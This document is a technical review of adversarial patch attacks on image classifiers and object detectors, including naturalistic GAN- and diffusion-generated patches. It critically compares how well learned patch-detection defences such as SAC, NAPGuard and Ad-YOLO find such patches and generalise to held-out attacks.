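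Later work on low-visibility patches indicates that the pixel budget is a poor measure of how hard a patch is to segment. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) introduced a patch designed to be invisible to people and compared it with four earlier attacks. Each patch covered 14% of an ImageNet photograph and was meant to make a classifier output "toaster". The attacker knew the classifier but did not optimise the patches against any defence.

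One of the four earlier attacks was masked PGD with a budget of 16/255, or about 0.06, which is lower than any budget in Liu and colleagues' test. It succeeded on 97.8% of images without a defence, 11.6% with SAC, and 68% to 96% with the other five defences in the comparison. SAC's training on PGD probably helped, since the noise may keep a recognisable pattern even when faint.

The new patch succeeded on 99.5% of images without a defence and on 100% with SAC, although SAC held the other four attacks to success rates between 2.7% and 11.6%. The new attack sets no fixed limit on how far a pixel can change, and it differs from low-budget PGD in how its patches look. In a study, 28 participants picked out the altered image in 94.5% of comparisons involving the PGD patches, but in only 4.2% of those involving the new ones.

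The low attack success rates may somewhat overstate how well SAC defends. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier answered "toaster", so an image counted as defended even if SAC masked it so heavily that the classifier gave a different wrong answer. This cannot explain the 100% result, where the classifier still answered "toaster" after SAC had processed the image.

Xu and colleagues describe a similar failure in PatchZero. The segmenter completely missed a patch whose texture resembled the background behind it. A segmenter may therefore miss a patch that would stand out against a different background.

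### Training on a single patch

*The Unseen Adversaries* studied whole-image detectors instead of segmenters and used a hold-out test to measure the effect of new patches. Each detector uses a pretrained network to convert the image into numerical features and a simple classifier trained on those features.

In every round, the classifier trained on 1,200 clean images and 1,200 images containing the same patch, and the test images contained the other nine patches in a set of ten. The best combination of network and classifier averaged 79.9% accuracy on COCO photographs and 76.9% on ImageNet photographs. When the test images contained the training patch, the best combination averaged 99.3% and 99.0%. If the test sets were balanced like the training sets, guessing would score 50%, and the fall from 99% to about 78% would remove more than two fifths of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

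Different combinations of network and classifier did best on familiar and new patches. On familiar patches, the best was VGG16, a convolutional network, with AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many simple decision rules. On new patches, it was a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into tiles and relates every tile to all the others, with a linear classifier. Much of the difference came from the network. With the same linear classifier, VGG16's accuracy was about 98% on familiar patches and 70% on new ones, while the transformer's was about 97% and 78%.

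With the transformer and linear classifier, average accuracy on the nine new COCO patches ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on the training patch. Adding random noise to the test images, as a poor camera might, lowered the overall averages to about 74% on COCO and 71% on ImageNet.

All ten patches came from one attack algorithm, so these results do not test new algorithms. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, made each patch as a 50×50 square, with the same procedure and against the same three classifiers. Only the target class differed, so one patch makes a classifier label an image as a banana and another as a typewriter keyboard. Changing the target alone lowered the score by about 20 points.

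Differences in the training sets may explain why this result seems to conflict with SAC's near-perfect transfer from PGD to MIM. Each classifier here trained on one picture pasted onto 1,200 photographs, so it could do well by memorising that picture's colours and shapes. SAC's segmenter trained on tens of thousands of different patches, so it had to learn something they had in common. The hold-out test is therefore good evidence that a detector can memorise a patch, but a poor guide to how much accuracy SAC would lose on a new attack.

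### Printed patches in APRICOT

SAC's test on printed patches also used different patches for training and testing. The photographs came from *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019). Twenty volunteers took them with their phones in public places, at various distances and angles. A patch typically fills about 2% of the picture.

The sixty patches cover every combination of ten target objects, two shapes (circle and square) and three detectors. Braunegg and colleagues made them all by the same method, which optimises a patch over many random positions, sizes and rotations so that it still works when photographed. They put six patches in one set of 138 photographs and the other 54 in a second set of 873, and different photographers took each set. Training a segmenter on one set and testing it on the other therefore measures how well it handles new patches, scenes and cameras,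 but not patches made by a new attack algorithm.

APRICOT came with only a box around each patch, so Liu and colleagues released their hand-traced masks as a separate dataset, APRICOT-Mask. They trained SAC's printed-patch segmenter on photographs from the larger set and tested it on the smaller one.

An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the patch's target object with a confidence above 0.30, in a box that overlapped the patch by at least 10%. SAC cut the number of successful attacks from 11 to 3. Local gradients smoothing, the best of the other defences, left 7. Blurring left 10, JPEG compression left 11, and a detector trained on adversarial images allowed 12, one more than with no defence.

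The tests with SAC and with no defence used the same photographs, which makes the small numbers less of a problem when comparing them. If the three attacks that succeeded against SAC were among the eleven that succeeded with no defence, SAC stopped eight attacks and caused no new successes, which would be unlikely by chance. But photographs of the same patch are not independent, and all eleven successes could have come from one or two of the six patches. The gap of four photographs between SAC and local gradients smoothing is too small to rank them with confidence.

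The attack was already weak because the patches targeted other detectors. Braunegg and colleagues found that even against the detectors they were made for, the printed patches produced the target object in only 3% to 17% of photographs. With Faster R-CNN, the patches caused a false detection of some kind in 38% of all the photographs, and detection of the target object in 11%. Liu and colleagues counted only the target object, so their result leaves out false detections of other objects, which are probably the patches' most frequent effect. It also leaves out any false detections caused by SAC's own black masks.

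Another experiment by Braunegg and colleagues helps explain what a patch finder learns. They trained versions of a Faster R-CNN detector to draw boxes around patches pasted digitally onto COCO photographs, then tested them on the printed patches in the larger APRICOT set. Some versions trained on adversarial patches and others on patches of random noise. The table gives AP at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

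| Patches in the training images | Detector trained on patches and ordinary objects | Detector trained on patches only |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, full strength | 94.3 | 73.9 |
| Adversarial, varied strength | 93.7 | 61.5 |
| Random noise | 93.6 | 47.8 |

In the left column, a detector that had never trained on an adversarial patch did almost as well as one that had. Braunegg and colleagues conclude that shape, colour and strength of texture are enough to find these patches. The detector's most confident mistakes support this, as they were mostly colourful, highly textured objects. Reliance on these features may also explain why patch finders transfer well between conspicuous attacks, since the features can be detected regardless of which algorithm made the patch.

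The right column is probably the better guide to SAC and PatchZero, whose segmenters also learn only to separate patches from everything else. Training on adversarial patches makes a large difference in that column, so the detectors there must have learned something more specific than visual noise. Learning to recognise ordinary objects apparently helps a detector rule out harmless textures, which makes the exact appearance of the training patches less important.

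Despite the high scores, Braunegg and colleagues warned that a detector trained this way might fail on new attacks, and that an attacker could probably evade it by making patches closer in colour and texture to natural scenes.

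## Why do natural-looking patches escape?

Patches that look like ordinary pictures escape SAC almost completely, and other learned patch finders also detect them poorly. In some tests these patches are also weak attacks, so the defence has little damage to undo, but stronger versions escape too. Some researchers think the patches escape because their fine detail resembles their surroundings, while others think they look too different from the training patches. The second explanation fits the published results somewhat better, but no experiment has isolated either cause.

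### How an attacker makes a naturalistic patch

PGD and similar attacks set the patch's pixels directly, so the result can be any pattern at all. To make a naturalistic patch, the attacker instead searches among the outputs of an image generator that has learned from photographs. If L is the detector's confidence that it sees a person, P the patch, G the generator and z the generator's input, the attacker stops looking for the P that minimises L(P) and looks for the z that minimises

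L(G(z))

The attacker backpropagates through the detector and the generator to adjust the generator's input, z. The generator itself stays fixed, so the patch is always an image it can produce.

*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) makes patches with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real photographs. Later papers call this attack GNAP. *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) makes patches with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in steps. This attack is known as DM-NAP.

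DM-NAP starts with a picture generated from a text prompt, such as one for a photo of a Pomeranian. In each round, it adds noise until the picture is about halfway to pure noise, removes the noise in three steps guided by the same prompt, and pastes the result onto people in training photographs. It then changes the picture to lower the detector's highest confidence in a person, with a penalty for pictures that aren't smooth. The added noise gives the search new variations to try, and the prompt keeps the subject recognisable.

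Lin and colleagues asked 114 people to rate patches as natural or unnatural. DM-NAP patches were rated natural 69% of the time, compared with 14% for GNAP patches and 3% for AdvPatch, an older attack that sets the pixels directly.

### How learned patch finders do

Zheng and colleagues compared GNAP and DM-NAP with three attacks that produce conspicuous patches: T-SEA, AdvPatch and TC-EGA, which makes a texture that can cover clothing. Besides SAC and NAPGuard, the table includes Ad-YOLO, which adds "patch" to the objects a YOLO detector can identify. Overlap is SmIoU, the pooled overlap between predicted and true patch masks, as a percentage. Gain is the change in person AP when the defence is switched on.

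| Attack | Undefended AP | SAC overlap | SAC gain | Ad-YOLO overlap | Ad-YOLO gain | NAPGuard overlap | NAPGuard gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 21.22 | 12.22 | 22.39 | 19.73 | 77.18 | 42.64 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | 31.84 | 14.34 | 35.90 | 19.91 | 49.23 | 23.79 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 20.92 | 18.48 | 17.85 | 23.45 | 65.18 | 40.47 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 4.61 | 2.00 | 10.59 | 7.78 |
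| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 1.32 | 0.19 | 1.84 | 0.93 | 35.01 | 2.78 |

SAC's overlap with the GNAP patches is 0.07%. Because SAC seldom marks harmless pixels, this means it found roughly seven in every 10,000 patch pixels. Ad-YOLO does only slightly better. NAPGuard, which was designed for naturalistic patches, finds them better than SAC and Ad-YOLO do, but still much less well than it finds T-SEA patches.

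Patches can apparently escape without looking convincing to people. SAC marked even less of the GNAP patches than of the DM-NAP patches, although people rated the GNAP patches as natural much less often. Using a generator is also not enough for a patch to escape. TC-EGA also searches a generator's inputs, but its generator learns to make adversarial textures instead of realistic pictures, and SAC found more of the TC-EGA patches than of any others in the table.

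Of the two naturalistic attacks, NAPGuard's predictions overlap DM-NAP patches more than three times as well as GNAP patches, yet it restores less AP against DM-NAP. It may have found DM-NAP patches mainly where they did little harm, though this can't be confirmed from the averages.

### Weak attacks leave less to restore

The naturalistic patches in this comparison did much less damage than the others. GNAP and DM-NAP lowered AP by about 19 and 21 points from the clean average of 92.70, while the other three attacks lowered it by 48 to 59. A gain of 40 points was therefore impossible on the naturalistic patches.

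The weakness of the naturalistic attacks explains only part of why defenses restore less AP against them. As a share of the AP lost to each attack, SAC recovers 22% to 31% for the three conspicuous attacks and at most 1% for the two naturalistic ones, GNAP and DM-NAP. NAPGuard recovers 49% to 76% for the conspicuous attacks, 40% for GNAP and 13% for DM-NAP. The AP lost to naturalistic attacks is at least partly recoverable, since PAD restored 10 points against GNAP and 13 against DM-NAP.

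In this comparison, a naturalistic patch would be a poor choice for an attacker facing SAC. With SAC on, person AP was 73.47 under GNAP's naturalistic patch but 48.79 under T-SEA's conspicuous one, even though SAC had removed part of the T-SEA patch.

The natural-looking patches in APDE may be unusually weak, however. Lin and colleagues scored nine detectors on a scale where performance on clean images is 100. A patch of random noise lowered the average to 72.78, and a generated picture with no adversarial optimisation lowered it to 66.21. In APDE, GNAP and DM-NAP left the detectors at 79% and 77% of their clean AP, so they did no more harm than those non-adversarial patches. Yet when Lin and colleagues tested DM-NAP patches on the detectors the patches were made for, the scores ranged from 8 to 38 and averaged 21. The images and scoring differ between the two evaluations, and patch size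 may too, but the gap is large.

Lin and colleagues' test of SAC is therefore important because it used strong naturalistic patches. The table shows the YOLOv2 detector's mAP on the same scale.

| Attack | Without SAC | With SAC |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 2.68 | 24.53 |
| GNAP | 12.06 | 16.32 |
| DM-NAP | 11.62 | 11.62 |

Here an attacker facing SAC would do better with naturalistic patches. AdvPatch did the most damage without a defence but the least once SAC was applied. SAC did not reduce DM-NAP's effect at all, so DM-NAP can't have escaped in APDE simply because its patches were too weak to leave an adversarial pattern.

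The undefended scores in APDE's five-attack comparison are also hard to reconcile with the average of 30.74 in its main comparison, which covers eight attacks. The five scores in the table above would put that average above 31 even if the other three attacks had reduced AP to zero. Zheng and colleagues do not say which detectors they used for the five-attack comparison, so it may cover only some of them. SAC's average gain is 9 points in the five-attack comparison and 30 in the main one, so its benefit across the whole benchmark may be smaller than the main comparison suggests.

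### Does a natural look have to weaken the attack?

Restricting the search to realistic pictures excludes many patterns that would fool the detector. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-NAT*, argue that earlier attacks narrowed the search further by fixing the picture's subject in advance. When they kept the prompt fixed and optimised only the diffusion model's starting noise, YOLOv3's AP ranged from 24 for a prompt about a dog to 60 for one about a field of sunflowers.

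Diff-NAT therefore optimises both the noise and the word that names the patch's subject, so a search that starts with a dog can end with a bird. It reduced YOLOv2's AP to 4.37, while the best earlier naturalistic attack in the comparison reduced it to 9.70. *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2025) also reports a natural-looking attack about as strong as the best conspicuous ones.

In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, making the patch look natural had already weakened the attack only slightly. When they stopped using the text prompt during optimisation, the patch lost its natural look, but the mAP of a small YOLOv4 detector fell only from 8.45 to 8.21. Yan and colleagues report no tests against defences, so it is unclear whether their stronger patches escape as completely as DM-NAP does. Widening the search could produce pictures with textures that are easier for a segmenter to recognise.

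### The case for high-frequency detail

The high-frequency components of an image are the rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, such as the weave of a cloth, as opposed to slow changes such as the shading across a wall. In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial patterns are mostly in these components, and that naturalistic patches are hard to find because their high frequencies resemble those of the surrounding scene.

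The paper offers little direct evidence. It cites earlier findings about adversarial images in general and assumes that patches behave the same way. Its frequency plot shows that GNAP images are closer than AdvPatch images to clean images at high frequencies, but it does not show that a patch finder uses this difference.

NAPGuard tries to overcome the problem during training and again when it examines a new image. It starts with a YOLOv5 detector that has "patch" as its only class. For each training image x, it makes a sharpened copy

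G(x) = x − ∇²x

The Laplacian, ∇²x, measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, and subtracting it exaggerates fine detail across the whole image. The patch then stands out less from its surroundings at high frequencies, much as a naturalistic patch would. Training minimises

(1 − α)L_d + αL_a + βL_p

L_d is the usual detection loss on the original image, and L_a is the same loss on the sharpened copy. L_p is the mean squared difference between the network's internal features for the two versions. Keeping L_p small encourages the network to learn features that stay stable when the surroundings gain detail. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 10.

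NAPGuard first filters the high frequencies out of a new image. It then blurs the original wherever the filtered version exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations. This is meant to weaken natural features so that adversarial ones stand out, but the rule seems to select unusually bright areas, which aren't necessarily the most natural-looking ones.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the training step. Wu and colleagues measured AP for finding patches, averaged over GNAP, DM-NAP and LAP, a third naturalistic attack. An ordinary YOLOv5 patch detector scored 52.9. The training step alone raised this to 90.9, the blurring step alone to 54.0, and both together to 91.0.

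According to the supplement to *NAPGuard*, adding only the detection loss on sharpened copies, without L_p, raised patch AP on DM-NAP from 54 to 91. This is good evidence that sharpening helps, but weaker evidence that high frequencies explain why naturalistic patches escape. Sharpened copies also make the training set more varied, which could help by itself.

The same experiments do not show that SAC fails on naturalistic patches because they look natural. Wu and colleagues retrained SAC by its original procedure, and it scored zero on all three naturalistic attacks, which they attribute to the patches' deceptive appearance. But SAC also scored zero on the conspicuous T-SEA and AdvCloak patches. It may also have marked parts of some patches without reaching the 0.5 overlap needed to count as a detection.

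NAPGuard's scores also differ greatly between its developers' tests and APDE, Zheng and colleagues' comparison. In the developers' tests, it found GNAP patches with an AP of 88 and DM-NAP patches with an AP of 99, but in APDE its masks overlapped them by only 11% and 35%. One possible reason is that the developers' test reused photographs from the training set. That set included two GNAP dog patches, each pasted onto about four fifths of the 288 INRIA-Person test photographs. The DM-NAP test images came from the same 288, so the detector had probably already learned where patches appeared in most of them.

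### The case for unfamiliar distributions

Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of all five attacks and found little difference at high frequencies between naturalistic and conspicuous patches. This is plausible because attacks of both kinds include a smoothness penalty that suppresses fine detail. But their plots use a logarithmic scale. Doubling a component's strength moves it by at most one unit on an axis 15 to 20 units long, so a difference large enough for a neural network to use could look minor.

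They conclude that patch finders miss naturalistic patches because these come from a different data distribution, meaning that their overall appearance is unlike that of other patches. Lin and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that SAC failed on DM-NAP because it had trained on noise patches. Zheng and colleagues support the idea with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. A pretrained network called Inception converts each image into a list of numerical features. If the features have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁ in one collection, and μ₂ and Σ₂ in the other, then

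FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

The first term measures how far apart the average features are. The second measures how differently the features vary within each collection. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two identical collections have an FID of zero.

The table gives the distance from T-SEA for patches made against three detectors. DDETR is a detector based on a transformer.

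| Compared with T-SEA | DDETR | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 61.4 | 56.6 | 63.0 |
| TC-EGA | 97.2 | 75.2 | 162.7 |
| GNAP | 119.2 | 149.5 | 90.5 |
| DM-NAP | 106.6 | 154.9 | 184.4 |
| Clean images | 94.3 | 102.0 | 68.5 |

For DDETR and Faster R-CNN, both naturalistic attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, are farther from T-SEA than the conspicuous attacks are, as the argument implies. With Faster R-CNN, they are also farther from clean images (159 and 156) than the conspicuous attacks are (91 to 127). If naturalistic patches escaped by making an image look ordinary, we would expect them to be closer to clean images, at least in Inception features.

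The pattern does not hold for YOLOv2, where the conspicuous TC-EGA patch is far from the other conspicuous patches and also escapes Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. With NAPGuard, YOLOv2 scored 47.48 AP against TC-EGA, compared with 55.92 against DM-NAP, 68.44 against AdvPatch and 72.87 against T-SEA. Zheng and colleagues treat this exception as support for their view, and it does suggest that a patch can escape by being unusual without looking natural. By the same reasoning, the GNAP patch for YOLOv2 should be easier to find, because it is fairly close to both T-SEA and AdvPatch, but they give no separate score for it.

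The distances also aren't measured from the PGD patches that SAC's segmenter trained on, which would be the most important comparison for SAC. Distance from T-SEA is more relevant to NAPGuard, whose training set included five T-SEA patches. But NAPGuard overlapped the GNAP patches in APDE by only 11%, even though they are dogs and its training set included two GNAP dogs. Either dogs optimised against different detectors differ greatly in the features NAPGuard relies on, or unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain why these patches escape.

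The evidence is also correlational and rests on few patches. Each attack contributes one patch per detector, so an FID score may depend largely on what that one picture shows. Inception was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which include many breeds of dog, so it would probably separate a Pomeranian from a blotchy pattern whether or not either was adversarial. The two explanations also overlap, because a patch's frequency content is part of its appearance and can affect its FID.

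Changing the training data tests the distribution argument more directly. In the appendix to *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned SAC on 10,000 COCO images, each containing one of 1,000 diffusion patches. This raised YOLOv2's score under DM-NAP from 11.62 to 29.19, so unfamiliarity was part of the problem. But YOLOv2 scored 75.46 with a patch of random noise, which hides part of the person without being adversarial. Fine-tuning therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between the DM-NAP and random-noise scores.

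## Does training on more varied patches close the gap?

Retraining on a larger and more varied set of patches closes much of the gap, at least for new patches that resemble the training set. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on APDE, it did nearly as well against two attacks missing from the training data as against five in it. Variety may not have been the cause, because a much smaller training set produced most of the gain on one of the two attacks.

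### The two held-out attacks

Both held-out attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, make patches for clothing. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, introduced AdvCloak, a patch of 250×150 pixels with roughly the proportions of a torso. The attack pastes the patch over every person in a set of photographs and adjusts its pixels to lower the detector's scores. A detector considers hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, and if even one box over a person keeps a high score, the detector still reports the person. If Sᵢ is the score of box i and P is the patch, the attack minimises

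E[ Σᵢ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)² ] + γ · TV(P)

E is the average over photographs and random changes in lighting, angle and position. TV(P) is a smoothness penalty with weight γ. A box with a score below −1 adds nothing to the sum, so the attack concentrates on boxes that could still produce a detection. A patch made this way against YOLOv2 cut the detector's person AP from 63.6 to 10.7, while a patch of random noise cut it only to 52.0.

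That patch contains shapes resembling people and umbrellas. It looks so much like a crowd scene by the painter Georges Seurat that *Making an Invisibility Cloak* uses a crop of the painting as a control. The patch looks very different from PGD noise, which makes SAC's failure on AdvCloak less surprising.

*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) introduced AdvTshirt, which uses thin-plate splines to model how a shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves. These splines are smooth warps that map anchor points in one video frame to their positions in another. An earlier patch printed on a T-shirt succeeded only 18% of the time.

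Zheng and colleagues used these warps when they reproduced both attacks. They made AdvCloak patches against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, and an AdvTshirt patch against YOLOv2 only.

### Scores before and after retraining

Zheng and colleagues put 60% of the APDE images in a training set and 40% in a test set. They removed AdvCloak, AdvTshirt and the appearing attack from the training set, which left up to 90 patches, and retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. The table gives person AP after retraining, with the gain over the original version in brackets.

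| Attack | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 71.61 (+19.79) | 72.47 (+5.86) | 86.31 (+2.70) |
| TC-EGA | 71.36 (+13.20) | 70.91 (+7.42) | 85.30 (+16.79) |
| AdvPatch | 73.29 (+16.76) | 72.07 (+6.53) | 85.10 (+6.65) |
| GNAP | 76.86 (+6.83) | 78.52 (+5.58) | 85.42 (+6.46) |
| DM-NAP | 76.48 (+7.98) | 76.83 (+7.57) | 85.71 (+14.34) |
| AdvCloak (held out) | 71.29 (+67.12) | 22.36 (+4.07) | 73.16 (+20.95) |
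| AdvTshirt (held out) | 64.47 (+30.20) | 37.53 (+29.34) | 70.89 (+20.68) |

The retrained SAC scores about the same on AdvCloak as on T-SEA and TC-EGA, which were both in its training set. Its score on AdvTshirt is lower, but AdvTshirt targets YOLOv2, which reaches only 82.19 even on clean images, compared with an average of 92.70 for all 11 detectors. On AdvTshirt, SAC reaches 78% of YOLOv2's clean score. If the scores for the five training attacks are averages over all the detectors, SAC reaches 77% to 83% of the average clean score on those. By this measure, there is almost no gap left between familiar and held-out attacks.

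NAPGuard still has a small gap, with 86% of the clean score on AdvTshirt compared with 92% to 93% on the training attacks. Ad-YOLO still has a very large gap. It scores above 70 on every attack in its training set but only 22.36 on AdvCloak, so little of what it learned transfers to AdvCloak.

Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.09 points, the mean of all 21 gains in the table. The gains average 9.6 points on the training attacks and 28.7 on the held-out ones, where the original scores were much lower and left more room to improve. Without SAC's result on AdvCloak, the overall average would be 12.5.

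Even when SAC and NAPGuard are both retrained on more data, SAC trails by 9 to 15 points on each of the five attacks in the training set, so the choice of defence still matters when the training patches are the same.

### What SAC's improvement shows

SAC's rise from 4.17 to 71.29 on AdvCloak shows that its type of network can find these patches, so the original failure must have come largely from the training data. Training on the right kind of photograph was evidently not enough without also changing the patches. When Wu and colleagues retrained SAC on PGD patches, they used photographs from INRIA-Person as well as COCO, but its AP for finding patches was still zero on AdvCloak and only 19 on AdvTshirt.

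The original SAC already found part of the AdvTshirt patch. Ad-YOLO scored 8.19 on this attack before retraining. A defence that misses a patch leaves the detector's undefended score unchanged, so the undefended score was probably no higher than about 8. SAC's 34.27 is well above that. Zheng and colleagues show one example in which the retrained segmenter covers an AdvTshirt patch more completely than the original did.

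The retrained segmenter may also have learned to find patches by finding people, since every labelled person in APDE's hiding attacks carries a patch. Zheng and colleagues do not say whether the training and test sets share photographs. If the sets do, SAC could have trained on dozens of copies of a test photograph, each with different patches on the same people. Placing AdvCloak patches on walls and furniture in new photographs would show how much SAC relies on the appearance of the patches themselves.

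### Variety, image count or likeness

In their supplement, Zheng and colleagues compare APDE as training data with two older collections, APRICOT (the set of photographed patches) and Generalized Adversarial Patch (GAP), which Wu and colleagues built to train and test NAPGuard. The table gives person AP on the held-out attacks.

| Training data | SAC, AdvCloak | SAC, AdvTshirt | Ad-YOLO, AdvCloak | Ad-YOLO, AdvTshirt | NAPGuard, AdvCloak | NAPGuard, AdvTshirt |
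|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.17 | 34.27 | 18.29 | 8.19 | 52.21 | 50.21 |
| APRICOT | – | – | 14.43 | 17.31 | 43.85 | 41.27 |
| GAP | 63.19 | 45.06 | 21.04 | 29.83 | Same as original | Same as original |
| APDE | 71.29 | 64.47 | 22.36 | 37.53 | 73.16 | 70.89 |

NAPGuard was originally trained on GAP, so it has no separate GAP result. SAC has no APRICOT result, although APRICOT-Mask supplies the pixel masks it would need.

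GAP contains 25 patches and 9,266 images, but its training portion is much less varied. Wu and colleagues say they put only seven patches in it, five from T-SEA and two GNAP dogs, and deliberately kept the others for testing. The T-SEA patches account for about nine tenths of the 5,617 training images. Zheng and colleagues do not say whether they retrained SAC on this portion or on all 23 GAP patches outside the two held-out attacks.

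GAP had far fewer patches and images than SAC's original training data, which included 50,000 adversarial images for COCO alone. Yet GAP raised SAC's score on AdvCloak by 59 points, 88% of the rise that APDE produced. Neither the number of images nor the number of different patches can explain this. A better explanation is that GAP's patches resemble AdvCloak. The T-SEA patches in GAP's training portion all target YOLO detectors, are meant to work on many images, and hide people, as AdvCloak does.

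Resemblance between training and test patches may matter less for AdvTshirt, where GAP produced only about a third of APDE's gain. APDE's training set had up to 90 patches and about ten times as many images as GAP's training portion. It also included attacks missing from GAP's, such as AdvPatch and the adversarial textures, and some of these may resemble AdvTshirt more closely than T-SEA does. APDE's larger gain could therefore be due to more varied patches, more images or closer resemblance to AdvTshirt.

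APRICOT has 60 patches, but NAPGuard scored 8 to 9 points lower when trained on it than when trained on GAP. Having many patches is evidently not enough if they are the wrong kind or appear in too few images. APRICOT's patches were all made with one method, and they make detectors report objects that aren't there instead of hiding people. It has only 1,011 photographs, with a median of 15 per patch, and Braunegg and colleagues did not intend it as a training set. APRICOT did help in one case, raising Ad-YOLO's AdvTshirt score from 8.19 to 17.31.

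Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences overfit when their training data covers a narrow range of patches. Their results are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if what mattered was having a few training patches similar to the test patches.

Fairly simple experiments could separate the explanations. Training NAPGuard on 1,011 images from GAP would show whether APRICOT's small size explains its low scores. To measure the effect of variety, Zheng and colleagues could train on a fixed number of APDE images while increasing the number of patches from seven to 90. To measure the effect of likeness, they could keep both numbers fixed and remove one family of attacks at a time. Removing both GNAP and DM-NAP would be especially informative, because it would show whether training on many conspicuous patches helps a defence find natural-looking ones.

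### Better training on the same patches

A defence can also get better at detecting unfamiliar patches without training on new ones. An ordinary YOLOv5 patch detector trained on GAP's training set found AdvCloak patches with an AP of 59.9 and AdvTshirt patches with an AP of 42.1. NAPGuard's training step, which uses sharpened copies of the images, raised these scores to 91.2 and 66.0. With only the term that keeps the network's features stable under sharpening, the scores were 87.5 and 83.7, so the complete method did worse on AdvTshirt than this term alone.

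The benefit depended on the network. With YOLOv3 as the patch detector, the full NAPGuard method raised AP on AdvTshirt from 54 to 96. With the much smaller YOLOv3-tiny, it raised AP on AdvTshirt only from 59 to 63 and slightly lowered AP on AdvCloak. Each of these scores comes from one patch on 100 photographs, so small differences mean little.

Wu and colleagues also divided GAP's test patches into three levels by how badly the ordinary patch detector did on them. That detector's AP was 95 on the easiest level, 63 on the middle and 27 on the hardest. NAPGuard scored 84 on the middle level and 88 on the hardest, which suggests that its training step had removed this drop in AP. *SpaNN* tested whether NAPGuard detected that an image had been attacked, and on that measure found a clear drop from the middle level to the hardest.

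Ad-YOLO's poor transfer is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the 80 ordinary object classes it has to learn alongside "patch". On GAP, Ad-YOLO found AdvCloak patches with an AP of 10.3, compared with 59.9 for the detector trained on patches alone. However, Braunegg and colleagues found that learning ordinary objects made Faster R-CNN better at finding printed patches. Ad-YOLO also gained 29 points on AdvTshirt from retraining on APDE, so the extra classes do not always prevent it from generalising.

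### Limits of the retraining result

Two held-out attacks are a small sample, and these two are similar. Both hide people, both use the same kind of cloth warp, and Zheng and colleagues tested them on at most two detectors. The training set contained several patches made to hide people from those detectors. The experiment therefore shows transfer to a related attack, but offers little evidence about a patch on a car or one that targets a new kind of detector.

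APDE scaled and placed the held-out patches the same way as the thousands of patches used to retrain the defences. In Wu and colleagues' tests, NAPGuard, trained only on GAP, reached person APs of 77.8 on AdvCloak and 75.1 on AdvTshirt, higher than its scores in APDE even after retraining. Their attack was probably weaker, because they used patches made for YOLOv2 against YOLOv5, where the undefended AP was about 28. Still, testing the APDE-trained defences on GAP's copies of the two patches would show whether the improvement holds when patches are scaled and placed differently.

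Zheng and colleagues report effects on clean images only for the original defences. This matters because the new training set included GNAP and DM-NAP patches that show dogs. A segmenter that learns to mark pictures of dogs might also black out real dogs, and a score based only on people would not reflect that.

They also report no adaptive attack on the retrained defences. An earlier result for SAC gives some reason to expect that one would succeed. When Liu and colleagues trained SAC's segmenter only on ready-made PGD patches, it gave little protection against adaptive patches on COCO. A wider range of ready-made patches would probably force the attacker to search harder, but the training set would still contain no patches designed to evade the segmenter.

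### Cheaper patches and altered images

One obstacle to variety is that patches are slow to make. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster method, Incremental Patch Generation. The usual approach optimises a single patch on the attacker's entire image collection. IPG instead draws a random sample of about 550 images, optimises the patch on it for 200 passes, and then continues from that patch with a new sample. Each round produces another patch.

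IPG made 25 patches in 112.55 hours, while the usual method needed 49.40 hours for one, so IPG was about eleven times as fast per patch. Its patches were a little weaker, with an average attack success rate of 60.0% compared with 66.9%. Cutting the sample to 250 images reduced the time for 25 patches to 52.25 hours and the success rate to 57.9%.

Lee and colleagues then used 50 such patches to train the object detector itself, a version of YOLOv5, to withstand attacks. The success rate of the training patches fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. But when they ran the attack again on the retrained detector, the new patches succeeded 58.8% of the time, almost as often as before training.

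Even the result on the training patches may be too favourable. The retrained detector scored 75.5 mAP on images with those patches but only 46.8 on clean images, which makes little sense unless the two tests used different kinds of images. The patched images may have come from the training set, for example.

These results do not transfer directly to segmenters, but they suggest that generating patches faster is not enough. Training can also work better than these results show when the detector is continually exposed to new attacks. *PBCAT* (2025), which trains the detector on a combination of adversarial changes, reports person APs of 60.2 and 56.4 against two clothing-texture attacks in adaptive tests.

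Altering existing training images takes even less work, but *The Unseen Adversaries* found that it did little for whole-image patch detectors. Without alterations, the best detector was 85% accurate on unseen patches. Accuracy was 86% with random combinations of standard image changes, 86% with strong changes of colour and geometry, and 83% with parts of the training images blanked out. With noise added to the test images, the detector trained without alterations scored 80% and the others scored 78% to 81%.

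The paper also reports that adding noise during training lowered accuracy from 85.26% to 79.81%. But these figures match the unaugmented detector's scores on clean and noisy test images, so the drop may come from noise in the test images rather than in the training data.

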